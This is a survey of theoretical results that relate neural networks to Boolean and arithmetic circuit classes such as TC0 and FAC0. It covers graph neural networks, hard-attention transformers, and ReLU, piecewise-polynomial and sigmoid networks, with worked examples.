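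Barlag and colleagues describe the two theorems together as an exact correspondence, but a circuit can compute some functions of a graph that a network of this kind cannot. If a graph has no edges, no information passes between its vertices, so the network cannot add up all their values, while a circuit can do so with one gate. In the converse theorem, the input graph has exactly the connections that the computation needs.

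### One activation function for all vertices

If the circuit has activation gates, the simplest solution is to allow the same gates inside the vertices, and the proof then works as before. But a standard network applies the activation function to all vertices at the end of a layer. Barlag and colleagues also cover this case, under two further conditions.

The first is function-layer form, which requires a circuit in path-length normal form to have only one type of gate at each depth. The network can then use its activation function to compute a level of σ gates. But σ also acts on the vertices that still hold their gate numbers. Each of these vertices therefore first replaces its number r with some z such that σ(z) = r, and the activation function turns z back into r.

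In the circuit σ(6) + σ(9), where σ is the sigmoid, the addition gate is assigned the number ½. Its vertex switches to 0 just before the activation function acts. The sigmoid turns this 0 into ½, while the vertices of the two σ gates get σ(6) and σ(9). The next layer adds these two values.

The second condition is that σ must be injective on some countably infinite set, meaning that it takes a different value at every point of the set. This ensures that there are enough numbers to protect the gates of ever larger circuits. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent satisfy the condition, but the sign function does not, because it takes only three values.

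With these restrictions, the two directions no longer match exactly. The networks compute only functions in FAC0 with gates A, but the converse result applies only to circuits in function-layer form. Whether such circuits can simulate the networks is an open question.

### Grohe's bound for yes-or-no questions

Barlag and colleagues separate the limits of a network's operations from the limits of encoding its numbers as bits. But their theorem describes networks in terms of circuit classes about which little is known, especially when A contains the sigmoid. They acknowledge that, as a result, no meaningful experiments can be run yet.

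Grohe (2023), in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks*, relates graph neural networks directly to Boolean circuits. Vertices are labelled with bits, and the network answers a yes-or-no question about each vertex. There is one network for each graph size n, and all of them share the same depth bound. Since the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, Grohe defines a network's size as its number of neurons plus the sum of the absolute values of its parameters, and requires this size to be polynomial in n.

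The activation function σ must also be easy to approximate. For every ε > 0 there must be a continuous piecewise linear function L with

|σ(x) − L(x)| ≤ ε|σ(x)| + ε for all x,

whose parameters are rational and have a total number of bits polynomial in 1/ε. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent qualify. The step function does not, because no continuous function can stay close to it on both sides of its jump.

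Under these conditions, the network family can compute only queries in non-uniform TC0. The proof relies on the Lipschitz continuity of the feedforward networks inside the graph neural network, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Grohe can therefore replace the weights with rational numbers and the activation functions with piecewise linear ones, with only a small error. He then expresses the resulting rational arithmetic in a first-order logic with counting, in which quantifiers over vertices range only over the neighbours of the current vertex. Every query that this logic can express is in TC0.

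Here the converse requires stronger networks. Grohe gives each vertex random numbers as extra input and adds global readout, which also gives every vertex the combined state of all vertices. These networks answer exactly the questions in TC0 if they must be correct with probability at least ¾. The random numbers very probably give the vertices a definite order, which circuits have from the start but ordinary graph neural networks lack.

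Neither bound implies the other. Barlag and colleagues allow constants such as 2^(2ⁿ) and describe real-valued functions, while Grohe limits the weights and obtains a standard Boolean class. Grohe proves a stronger bound, uniform TC0, for a single network that has rational weights and piecewise linear activations and works on graphs of all sizes. *On the Computational Capability of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also proves a uniform TC0 bound, assuming rounded arithmetic with at most polynomially many bits per number and a constant number of layers.

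### Recurrent graph neural networks

A recurrent graph neural network repeats its layers until a stopping condition holds, so its depth can depend on the input. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits* (Barlag, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2026) matches these networks with recurrent arithmetic circuits, which run in rounds. Memory gates carry values from one round to the next. After each round, a halting function takes the round number and the values of certain gates as input, and outputs 1 to stop or 0 to continue. This function usually needs sign gates because its output jumps between 0 and 1.

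One of their examples computes the x-th Fibonacci number. Two memory gates a and b start at 1 and 0. Each round computes a + b, then sets b to the old value of a and a to the sum. The circuit stops in round x − 1 and outputs that round's sum. For x = 5, the sums are 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the output is 5. An ordinary circuit with x as its only input cannot do this, because it computes a polynomial in x and Fibonacci numbers grow faster than any polynomial.

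A graph neural network can be recurrent in two ways. Outer recurrence repeats the network's whole cycle of layers, while inner recurrence keeps the number of layers fixed but lets each vertex run a recurrent circuit. Recurrent arithmetic circuits can simulate networks with either or both kinds. Conversely, a network with outer recurrence can simulate any recurrent circuit that it receives as a graph, provided the network's vertices can use sign gates and the circuit's other gates.

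The earlier numbering of gates fails here because a vertex loses its number once the network has evaluated its gate, but the network must evaluate that gate again in the next round. Barlag and colleagues instead attach extra vertices to the graph so that each gate's vertex has a different number of neighbours. This number never changes, so it identifies the gate in every round.

The network's halting function receives the values of all vertices but not which value belongs to which vertex. Suppose at most q vertices hold results when halting is checked, and all other ordinary vertices hold 1. The simulation signals halting by writing the number 2 on q + 1 further vertices. If more than q vertices hold a 2, the signal must be present, because at most q of them can be results.

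Inner recurrence is weaker if the network applies activation functions only at the end of a layer. Such a network with L layers and the exponential as its activation function can apply the exponential at most L times in succession. A recurrent circuit can apply it as many times as the input requires. Barlag and colleagues use this difference to construct a function that these networks cannot compute but a network with outer recurrence can.

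### Transformers with average hard attention

Ehrmuth and Strieker study transformer encoders that map a sequence of vectors to another sequence of the same length. They prove that if such an encoder uses average hard attention, the function it computes is in FSAC0 with sign gates. Circuits for this class have addition gates with any number of inputs and multiplication gates with two. For decision problems, Strobl (2023) places transformers with average hard attention and rounded numbers in TC0 in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*.

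The proof again unrolls the layers. Each attention score is a sum of products of two numbers, and sign gates find the highest scores. For a fixed position i, the circuit counts for each j how many of the scores sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₙ exceed sᵢⱼ. This count cⱼ is 0 exactly when j is in the set Mᵢ of highest-scoring positions, so mⱼ = 1 − sign(cⱼ) is 1 for these positions and 0 for the others.

Averaging over Mᵢ also requires dividing by |Mᵢ|, which the circuit computes as the sum of the mⱼ. Since |Mᵢ| is an integer from 1 to n, the circuit can store 1/1, 1/2, …, 1/n as constants and use equality tests to select the right one. Circuits in the class can also compute the ReLU networks, which act on each position separately, because sign gates can be used to simulate ReLU gates. The positional encodings depend only on the position and the input length, so constant gates can supply them.

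Unrolling also works for other attention rules if the circuits have the gates to compute them. Softmax attention, for example, requires gates for the exponential and division.

### A transformer that evaluates circuits

For the converse, Ehrmuth and Strieker construct for each K a transformer with 2K layers that evaluates every circuit of this class with depth at most K, regardless of size. A transformer reads a sequence instead of a graph, so they encode the circuit as a list with one vector for each input gate, constant gate and wire. The vector for a wire from gate p to gate s contains the numbers s and p, the wire's position i among the wires entering gate s, the type of gate s, and a value that starts at 0.

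The circuit for (6 + 9) × 5 becomes eight vectors. Gates 1 to 3 are the inputs, gate 4 adds, gate 5 multiplies and gate 6 is the output. The circuit needs no delay gate.

| Vector | s | p | i | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | input | 6 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 0 | input | 9 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 | input | 5 |
| d | 4 | 1 | 1 | addition | 0 |
| e | 4 | 2 | 2 | addition | 0 |
| f | 5 | 4 | 1 | multiplication | 0 |
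| g | 5 | 3 | 2 | multiplication | 0 |
| h | 6 | 5 | 1 | output | 0 |

The transformer uses two layers for each level of the circuit. The first layer gives every wire the value of the gate it comes from, and the second combines the values of the wires entering the same gate.

To fetch a value, a wire whose p equals x must find the vectors whose s equals x. Attention can do this with the score

2xy − y² = x² − (y − x)²

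where y is the other vector's s. For fixed x, the score is highest when y = x. For example, wire f comes from gate 4, and its scores for s = 1, …, 6 are 7, 12, 15, 16, 15 and 12, so it selects the vectors of gate 4. The score is a dot product of (2x, −1) and (y, y²), as attention requires, once each vector also contains the constant 1 and the square of its s.

The second layer uses the same score, but now x is the wire's own s, so each wire attends to all wires entering the same gate. This gives the average of their values, whereas an addition gate needs the sum. The transformer therefore has to know the gate's fan-in k. Since the wires entering a gate have positions 1, …, k, an attention head that averages these positions obtains

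y = (1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2

and so k = 2y − 1. The first layer does this calculation and multiplies each fetched value by k in advance. For gate 4 the average position is 1.5, so k = 2. Wires d and e fetch 6 and 9 and store 12 and 18, whose average is the required sum, 15.

For multiplication, one head selects the first wire entering the gate and another selects the second, using a score with an extra term for the wire's position. The transformer then multiplies the two values. Gate 5 gives a wrong result in the first two layers because gate 4 is still 0 when wire f reads it. In the next two layers, gate 5 computes 15 × 5 = 75, and two more layers carry this to the output. The circuit has depth 3, so the transformer needs six layers.

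Hard attention can also compute the sign function, because the set of selected positions can change abruptly. Each vector has an entry b that is 1 for output wires and 0 otherwise, and a vector with value x gives every other vector the score x · b. If x is positive, attention selects the output wires, and the average of b over the selected vectors is 1. If x is negative, it selects the other vectors, and the average is 0. Doubling the average and subtracting 1 gives the sign. When x = 0, all scores are equal, and two extra heads detect this case.

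Averaging is essential only for addition gates with many inputs. If every gate has at most two inputs, attention that selects a single position is enough. The construction also works with rational numbers in place of real ones.

### Supplying the circuit and multiplying two numbers

The converse requires the input to contain the circuit's instructions, which the transformer then carries out. It therefore does not imply that a transformer can compute every function in FSAC0 with sign gates from x₁, …, xₙ alone. Ehrmuth and Strieker suggest that a transformer that generates further vectors, as language models generate text, could first write out the circuit and then evaluate it. This would extend the result to circuit families that a transformer can describe.

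The construction also replaces each layer's feedforward network with a fixed-size arithmetic circuit. Ehrmuth and Strieker note that the proof fails with ordinary feedforward networks because they cannot multiply two inputs. Attention does multiply queries by keys, but hard attention uses the products only to choose positions, then outputs an average of the values at those positions.

An average hard attention transformer with a linear input embedding, ReLU networks and no layer normalisation cannot compute x₁x₂ exactly for all real inputs. By the argument used to remove sign and ReLU gates from circuits, any ball of inputs contains a smaller ball on which every attention head attends to a fixed set of positions and every ReLU stays on one side of its threshold. On that smaller ball, each output of the transformer is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and x₁x₂ does not have this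 form on any ball. FSAC0 with sign gates is therefore a strict upper bound on what these transformers can compute.

Products can still influence a yes-or-no decision. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can test polynomial inequalities in how many times each word occurs in a text. One of its examples multiplies the counts of three words. The proof requires neither positional encodings nor masking, which restricts which positions each token can attend to.

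## Piecewise polynomial activations on Boolean inputs

For a large group of activation functions, constant-depth, polynomial-size networks that read a string of bits and answer yes or no decide exactly the same languages as constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits. Using real numbers in the middle of the computation doesn't let these networks decide more languages, even though a neuron can add numbers of any length in one step and send the result along one wire, while a threshold gate sends a single bit. This holds even though a weight can have infinitely many digits and so hold unlimited information.

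### Maass's theorem

Maass (1997) considered piecewise polynomial activation functions in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*. Such a function divides the real line into finitely many intervals and equals a polynomial on each, and it may jump between intervals. ReLU has the pieces 0 and z, and the step function has the pieces 0 and 1.

Maass proved that non-uniform TC0 contains every language decided by a family of networks with constant depth, polynomially many neurons, and piecewise polynomial activation functions with polynomially many pieces of bounded degree. The class is non-uniform because the weights for different input lengths can be unrelated. The weights can be any real numbers, as can the coefficients and breakpoints of the activation functions. A network accepts if its output is at least some threshold T, and its output on a rejected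 input can be arbitrarily close to T.

Some condition on the activation function is necessary, because Sontag had constructed a smooth increasing function that lets two neurons compute any Boolean function of n bits if the weights are large enough.

### A threshold gate from two ReLU neurons

The converse is easy. The step function is itself piecewise polynomial, so threshold circuits are already networks of this kind. ReLU networks can also decide every language in TC0, because two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate, as in the parity network for four bits. The expression

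ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

is 1 for whole numbers z ≥ 0, where neither ReLU changes its input, and 0 for z ≤ −1, where both ReLUs output 0. For example, z = −1 gives 0 − 0 = 0, z = 0 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and z = 3 gives 4 − 3 = 1. At z = −½ the expression is ½, so it fails for fractions.

A ReLU network can imitate a gate that tests whether w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ t. Let z = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ − t. If the weights and the threshold are integers, z is an integer for every Boolean input, so ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* replaces each gate of a circuit with this difference and allows two layers per gate. However, the next layer can do the subtraction as part of its own weighted sum, so a circuit of depth d needs only d layers and at most twice as many neurons as it has gates.

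### Muroga's bound for a single gate

The weights of a threshold gate can be arbitrary real numbers, so the construction also requires a way to make them integers. Consider the gate

πx₁ + √2x₂ + 1.5x₃ ≥ 4

It outputs 1 exactly when x₁ and at least one of the other two bits are 1. The gate 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 5 does the same. By Muroga's bound, every gate with m Boolean inputs can be replaced in this way by one with integer weights of size 2^(O(m log m)), which take O(m log m) bits each. According to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009), this bound was known by 1961.

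*On the size of weights for threshold gates* (Håstad, 1994) gives a short proof. Let H(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ − t. Since there are finitely many inputs, a small change to t ensures that H is never 0, and multiplying the weights and t by a large enough number then makes |H(x)| at least 1 on every input. Among all weights and thresholds that satisfy this condition and give the same outputs, we choose a set for which |H(x)| = 1 on as many inputs as possible.

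These equations have only one solution. Otherwise, one could move the weights and threshold along a line on which all the equations continue to hold, until |H(x)| reached 1 on a further input, and this would contradict the choice. In the example, four inputs give

| Input | Equation |
|---|---|
| 110 | w₁ + w₂ − t = 1 |
| 101 | w₁ + w₃ − t = 1 |
| 100 | w₁ − t = −1 |
| 011 | w₂ + w₃ − t = −1 |

and the only solution is w₁ = 4, w₂ = w₃ = 2 and t = 5.

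Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as a quotient of two determinants, with the same denominator for all unknowns. Multiplying by this denominator leaves integers. The matrices have m + 1 rows and very small entries, so their determinants cannot be very large. With bits written as −1 and 1, Håstad obtains the bound 2^(−m) · (m + 1)^((m+1)/2). For 100 inputs this is about 2²³⁶, so 237 bits per weight are enough. There are 2^m original conditions, one for each setting of the input bits, but the proof of Maass's theorem relies on the fact that the size of the solution depends only on the number of unknowns.

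Håstad also proved that the bound is nearly the best possible. For each m that is a power of 2, he constructed a threshold function of m inputs whose weights must be about 2^((m log m)/2 − m). Even a gate that compares two binary numbers of m/2 bits each needs weights of about 2^(m/2). Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov (1992) showed in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates* that an unweighted circuit of polynomial size and depth d + 1 can replace any polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth d, even one with weights this large.

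### Real weights in a ReLU network

Muroga's argument deals with each gate separately, because every gate receives bits and outputs a bit. In a ReLU network, a neuron receives real numbers that depend on all the earlier weights. Rounding one weight can change every later value, and a huge weight in a later layer magnifies the error. Maass therefore treats all the weights of a network as the unknowns in a single system of inequalities.

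Cramer's rule requires linear conditions, but a network multiplies weights from different layers together. In a network with only linear pieces, Maass removes these products by moving the weights towards the inputs. For ReLU, this uses the identity

c · ReLU(z) = ReLU(cz) for c > 0

The following network computes the parity of two bits:

π · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + √2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁) ≥ 1

Moving π and √2 inside gives

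ReLU(πx₁ − πx₂) + ReLU(√2x₂ − √2x₁) ≥ 1

In a deeper network, Maass repeats this step from the output back to the first layer. Only the signs of the weights between neurons remain, so the unknowns are the first-layer weights, the biases and T. A neuron that feeds several others would have to absorb several different weights, so Maass first makes a separate copy of it for each neuron it feeds. This copying expands a network with s neurons and depth d to at most about (3/2)s^(d−1) neurons.

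Next, we record which neurons are active in the original network for each Boolean input. An active neuron passes its input on unchanged and an inactive one outputs 0, so once the record is fixed, every value in the network is linear in the unknowns. The inequalities require each neuron to stay on its recorded piece and the final answer to stay the same. If the two neurons in the example have inputs a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₀ and b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₀, the inequalities are:

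| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | a₀ ≥ 0 | b₀ ≥ 0 | a₀ + b₀ + 1 ≤ T |
| 10 | a₁ + a₀ ≥ 0 | b₁ + b₀ + 1 ≤ 0 | a₁ + a₀ ≥ T |
| 01 | a₂ + a₀ + 1 ≤ 0 | b₂ + b₀ ≥ 0 | b₂ + b₀ ≥ T |
| 11 | a₁ + a₂ + a₀ ≥ 0 | b₁ + b₂ + b₀ ≥ 0 | a₁ + a₂ + a₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₀ + 1 ≤ T |

The added 1s turn strict inequalities such as a₀ + b₀ < T into non-strict ones. Multiplying all the unknowns by a large enough number always makes the two sides of each strict inequality differ by at least 1.

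The original weights solve this system, so by the same argument as for a single gate, it also has a rational solution. The numerators and denominators in that solution are at most (2w + 1)! · K^(2w+1), where w is the number of unknowns and K is the largest coefficient. For a ReLU network with Boolean inputs, K is 1, so each weight needs O(w log w) bits. In the example, one solution is a₁ = b₂ = 1, a₂ = b₁ = −1, a₀ = b₀ = 0 and T = 1, which replaces both π and √2 with 1.

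Other piecewise linear functions may have breakpoints away from 0, which must be scaled along with the weights. Maass treats the scale factors as unknowns too and divides them out at the end.

The bound also implies that a fixed arrangement of ReLU neurons with w weights can compute at most 2^(O(w² log w)) of the 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions on n inputs as its weights vary over all the real numbers. Specifying which of these functions the network computes therefore takes only O(w² log w) bits, even though the weights can have infinitely many digits.

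### From short weights to threshold gates

The remaining task is to do the network's arithmetic with threshold gates. The weights found above have a common denominator. Multiplying the first-layer weights, the biases and T by this denominator makes every value in the ReLU network an integer with polynomially many bits.

Each neuron adds up such integers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. To apply ReLU, the circuit uses AND gates to set every bit of the sum to 0 if the sum is negative. After the last layer, it compares the result with T. Each layer of neurons becomes a constant number of layers of gates, so the circuit has constant depth and polynomial size. For activation functions with other linear pieces, the circuit also compares each sum with the breakpoints and multiplies it by the slope of the piece it falls on.

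### Squares and higher powers

Moving weights towards the inputs doesn't make the conditions linear if a neuron squares its input. On bits, where x² = x,

(αx₁ + βx₂)² = α²x₁ + 2αβx₁x₂ + β²x₂

and the products of weights remain. Maass introduces a new unknown for each product and ignores the relations between them. For example, a network that accepts if (√2x₁ − √2x₂)² ≥ 1 also computes the parity of two bits. Let p, q and r stand for α², 2αβ and β². The conditions for the four inputs are

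1 ≤ T, p ≥ T, r ≥ T and p + q + r + 1 ≤ T

One solution is p = r = T = 1 and q = −3. No real weights α and β correspond to it, because if α² and β² are both 1, then 2αβ is either 2 or −2.

It still gives a threshold circuit, which tests whether x₁ − 3x₁x₂ + x₂ ≥ 1. This is true if and only if exactly one of the two bits is 1. In general, the circuit goes through the network layer by layer. It determines which piece each neuron uses, and therefore which products of weights appear in the neuron's output. It then adds the values assigned to these products and compares the sum with the next breakpoints. The inequalities guarantee that each comparison has the same result as in the original network. Constant depth and bounded degree keep the number of products polynomial, so the new unknowns are again short fractions.

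The theorem also covers networks that multiply two computed values, because

yz = ½((y + z)² − y² − z²)

and neurons that square their inputs can compute the right-hand side.

### Why the inputs and outputs must be bits

The theorem fails when a network must compute a real number exactly. Suppose n input bits specify which of the first n primes to multiply, and the network must output the square root of the product. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* constructs a ReLU network of constant width and depth n + 1 for this function, and proves that any ReLU network of width w and depth d that computes it exactly must have w^d at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

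For any input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it. The output is therefore a sum of products of weights, with one product for each unblocked path that starts at a bias or an input bit equal to 1. There are only O(w^d) paths, so all 2ⁿ outputs are sums of numbers from a single set of O(w^d) products. But the 2ⁿ square roots are linearly independent over the rational numbers, so none of them is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. The set must therefore contain at least 2ⁿ numbers. TC0 circuits can nevertheless compute the first polynomially many digits of the same function, so the function is hard only when the output must be exact.

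Whether inputs are real or Boolean also matters. A ReLU network of depth k can compute a sawtooth function with about 2^k teeth between 0 and 1, and Telgarsky used such functions to show that some deep networks have no equivalents of constant depth and polynomial size. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues contrast this result with threshold circuits on Boolean inputs in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021). The corresponding question for those circuits is whether TC0 differs from P/poly, which is still open.

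### The Boolean part of a real circuit class

Arithmetic circuits take real inputs, so comparing them with TC0 requires restricting those inputs to bits. The Boolean part of a set of real sequences is the subset of sequences that contain only zeros and ones. The Boolean part of a class of such sets consists of the Boolean parts of all its sets. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) traces the name to a 1995 paper by Cucker and Koiran. Some theorists also restrict the constants to 0 and 1, and *On Equivalent Characterizations of the Polynomial Hierarchy in Abstract Models of Computation* (2025) calls the result the constant-free Boolean part.

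By Maass's theorem, the Boolean part of FSAC0 with sign gates, where multiplication gates have two inputs, is exactly non-uniform TC0, even if the constants are arbitrary real numbers. Ehrmuth and Strieker's transformers with average hard attention compute only functions in FSAC0 with sign gates, so they decide only languages in non-uniform TC0, even without rounding.

The proof doesn't extend to FAC0 with sign gates, because a product of n sums can expand into exponentially many terms. But if the constants are fractions with polynomially many bits, a direct argument works. Suppose a circuit has size s, and the values entering some layer are fractions whose numerators and denominators have at most b bits. The product of up to s such fractions has a numerator and denominator of at most sb bits. The sum of up to s such fractions, written over the product of their denominators, needs at most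 about sb + log s bits, which is less than 2sb. A sign gate outputs only −1, 0 or 1. Each layer therefore makes the numbers at most 2s times as long, and after d layers they have at most (2s)^d · b bits.

For constant d, this length is polynomial in n. Threshold circuits of constant depth can add, multiply and compare integers of this length, even when a gate has many inputs, so each arithmetic gate can be replaced by such a circuit. The resulting circuit is in TC0. The argument fails at depth n, because repeated squaring can then produce exponentially long numbers.

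Conversely, these circuits can decide every language in TC0, and they don't need sign gates to do it. Let s now be the number of ones among three bits. The polynomial

s(s − 1)(7 − 2s)/6

has the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it computes their majority exactly. A similar polynomial exists for any number of bits, and a constant-depth arithmetic circuit of polynomial size can compute it. Replacing every majority gate in a TC0 circuit with such a polynomial gives an FAC0 circuit that is correct on all bit strings.

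The division by 6 is important. If all the constants are integers, one can follow the computation by tracking only whether each value is odd or even. Addition then becomes parity and multiplication becomes AND. A circuit that outputs only 0 or 1 is therefore equivalent to an AC0 circuit with parity gates, and Razborov showed that such circuits cannot compute majority. Allender, Ambainis and colleagues (1999) use this argument in *Bounded Depth Arithmetic Circuits* to show that integer circuits of constant depth cannot compute certain functions.

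Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply natural numbers can decide every language in TC0 with a single comparison at the end. Agrawal, Allender and Datta (1997), in *On TC^0, AC^0, and Arithmetic Circuits*, proved that a language is in TC0 exactly when, for some fixed k, such a circuit outputs 2^(n^k) on the length-n strings in the language and on no others.

### What the equality of classes hides

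TC0 allows any polynomial size and any constant depth, so two kinds of circuit can decide the same languages with very different numbers of wires. For parity, a first ReLU neuron can add up all n bits and send the sum s along one wire to each of n further neurons, and an output neuron can combine their values as in the formula for four bits. This takes about 3n wires. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same idea for sigmoid networks, and notes that threshold circuits of any constant depth need more than n^(1+c) wires for parity, where c is positive and depends on the depth. The two-layer threshold circuit for parity has about n² wires, or 10,000 for a hundred bits, compared with 300 for the ReLU network.

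Threshold circuits can also need more gates than ReLU networks. In the selection problem, the input consists of n data bits and the address of one of them, and the output is the bit at that address. Threshold circuits need at least about n/log n gates for this, but Koiran showed that ReLU networks need only about √n. For a million data bits, ignoring constant factors, a threshold circuit needs at least 50,000 gates and a ReLU network needs only 1,000.

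For some Boolean functions, a network that can square numbers needs only a fixed number of neurons, while threshold circuits need more gates as the number of input bits, n, grows. For example, such a network can decide whether the square of the number of ones in one bit string is at most the number of ones in another. One neuron squares the first count, and another compares the result with the second count. DasGupta and Schnitger (1996) proved in *Analog Versus Discrete Neural Networks* that, for a large class of smooth activation functions, two neurons can compute a family of Boolean functions that requires at least about log n threshold gates.

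Maass's conversion can also produce very large circuits. The exponent of s in the circuit size grows with the depth of the network, because neurons that feed several others must be copied. For a network with a million neurons and depth 4, the bound on the number of neurons after copying is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸, and the conversion then replaces each of these with a circuit that adds long integers.

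## Sigmoid and other activation functions

Maass's theorem does not cover the sigmoid, because the sigmoid is not a polynomial on any interval. The known upper bounds for sigmoid networks also depend on the size of the weights and how clearly the output separates accepted from rejected inputs. For some other activation functions, no upper bound holds unless the weights are restricted.

### Separation and three regimes

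A network computes a Boolean function f with separation ε if there is a threshold t such that its output is at most t when f(x) = 0 and more than t + ε when f(x) = 1. The separation is noticeable if ε is at least 1/n^k for some fixed k. If ε is 0, the network computes f without separation. A gap still exists for each n because there are only 2ⁿ inputs, but it can shrink arbitrarily fast as n grows.

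For example, a single neuron can compare two n-bit binary numbers X and Y by computing σ((X − Y)/2ⁿ), which is at least ½ exactly when X ≥ Y. None of its weights is larger than ½. But if X = Y − 1, the output is only about 2⁻ⁿ/4 below ½, so the separation is not noticeable. Multiplying the weights by 2ⁿ would widen the gap but make the weights exponentially large.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* distinguishes three regimes.

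| Regime | Weights | Separation | Known Boolean counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | polynomial | noticeable | majority circuits of the same depth |
| Small-weight | polynomial | not required | at depth 2 with integer weights, a threshold gate that reads majority gates |
| Unrestricted | any real numbers | not required | none |

Researchers disagree about how interesting the last two regimes are. In *A Comparison of the Computational Power of Sigmoid and Boolean Threshold Circuits*, Maass, Schnitger and Sontag set aside computation without separation because an infinitesimal change in one neuron's output could then reverse the answer. The 2026 paper accepts that real hardware may not resolve such small gaps, but defends studying them on the grounds that threshold circuits also allow a gate's weighted sum to come exponentially close to its threshold.

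### Robust networks and majority circuits

Maass and colleagues proved that, for every constant d, robust sigmoid networks of depth d and polynomial size compute the same functions as majority circuits of depth d and polynomial size. Their proof works for any nondecreasing, Lipschitz continuous activation function with values between 0 and 1 that approaches these limits at least as fast as 1/x^c for some c > 0.

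Replacing each sigmoid with a staircase function built from threshold gates turns a network into a circuit. For example, ten gates can have the same weights as the neuron, with thresholds set so that they switch on when σ(z) reaches 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. The number of gates that are on, divided by ten, is always within 0.05 of σ(z). At z = 1, σ(z) is about 0.73, so seven gates are on and the staircase gives 0.7. This adds no layer, because the next neuron already computes a weighted sum and can multiply each gate's output by a tenth of the original weight.

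Each layer magnifies errors by at most a polynomial factor, because the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼ and each neuron has polynomially many inputs with polynomial weights. The factor is still polynomial after a constant number of layers, so polynomially many steps per staircase are enough to keep the final error smaller than the separation. A threshold gate can then replace the output neuron. For a network of size s with weights up to W, the circuit has about (Ws)^d/ε gates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

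To convert a circuit back into a network, we replace its threshold gates with steep sigmoids. The gate x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 becomes the neuron σ(20(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 30), which outputs about 0.99995 for two ones and 0.00005 for one. With steep enough sigmoids, the errors stay small through all the layers and the final separation is constant. Converting a robust network into a circuit and back thus widens a separation of 1/n^k to a constant, but adds polynomially many neurons.

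Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019) point out in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* that the theorem gives an alternative definition of TC0: the class of functions that constant-depth neural networks of polynomial size with polynomial weights compute.

### Networks without separation

The staircase argument fails without separation, because the gap might be as small as 2^(−2ⁿ), and a staircase that fine would need far too many gates. Maass's method for piecewise polynomial activations, which replaces real weights with short fractions, does not work for the sigmoid either, because the sigmoid puts the weights in exponents.

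At depth 2, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* partly overcomes this. Let Wᵢ = e^(−wᵢ) and B = e^(−b). If the input bits are 1, 0 and 1, the neuron σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b) outputs

1/(1 + B·W₁·W₃)

Multiplying out the denominators gives one polynomial inequality in the new unknowns for each input, 2ⁿ in total. A theorem from algebraic geometry then guarantees a solution whose size depends on the number of unknowns and the degree of the polynomials, but not on the number of inequalities. So weights of size at most 2^(O(sn log(sn))) suffice for a depth-2 network with s neurons.

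This still does not place depth-2 networks in P/poly, because the numbers Wᵢ in the solution can have exponentially many digits. At depth 3 the substitution no longer produces polynomials, and no bound on the weights is known. So nobody knows whether polynomial-size circuits of any depth can simulate unrestricted sigmoid networks of constant depth. These networks may be only slightly more powerful than threshold circuits.

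Networks with small weights are better understood. In a depth-2 network with integer weights between −W and W and real biases between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron's weighted sum, before the bias is added, is one of at most 2nW + 1 integers. A combination of threshold gates can therefore reproduce the neuron's output exactly, and the output neuron becomes a threshold gate with arbitrary real weights.

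Conversely, such a network can imitate a threshold gate with huge weights that reads majority gates. It does this by storing information in its biases. The difference

σ(z + β + δ) − σ(z + β) ≈ δσ′(z + β)

comes from two neurons with output weights 1 and −1, yet it contributes an amount proportional to δ, which can be any small real number. Suitable combinations of these differences reproduce a majority gate with any required weight, scaled down by a common factor. The scaling shrinks the gap at the output, but the regime allows this.

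Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov showed that some functions with polynomial-size circuits of this mixed kind need exponentially large depth-2 majority circuits. So dropping the separation requirement makes small-weight networks exponentially more powerful at depth 2. These networks are still in TC0, because majority circuits can simulate the mixed circuits with one more layer.

### Where real values save resources

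The first proven advantage of sigmoids over threshold gates concerned a function of two n-bit strings that is 1 when exactly one of them has a majority of ones. Maass and colleagues compute it with five neurons in two layers, for every n. Let u be the fraction of ones in the first string minus ½, plus a tiny constant to break ties, and define v in the same way for the second string. The answer is 1 exactly when u and v have different signs, which is equivalent to |u − v| > |u + v|. The function

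Φ(z) = σ(z − 1) + σ(−z − 1)

has the same value at z and −z and increases with |z|, so the network only has to test whether Φ(u − v) > Φ(u + v). This takes four hidden neurons and an output neuron.

Depth-2 threshold circuits of constant size cannot compute this function, even with unrestricted weights. But a depth-3 threshold circuit can also compute it with five gates, so the advantage is only one layer.

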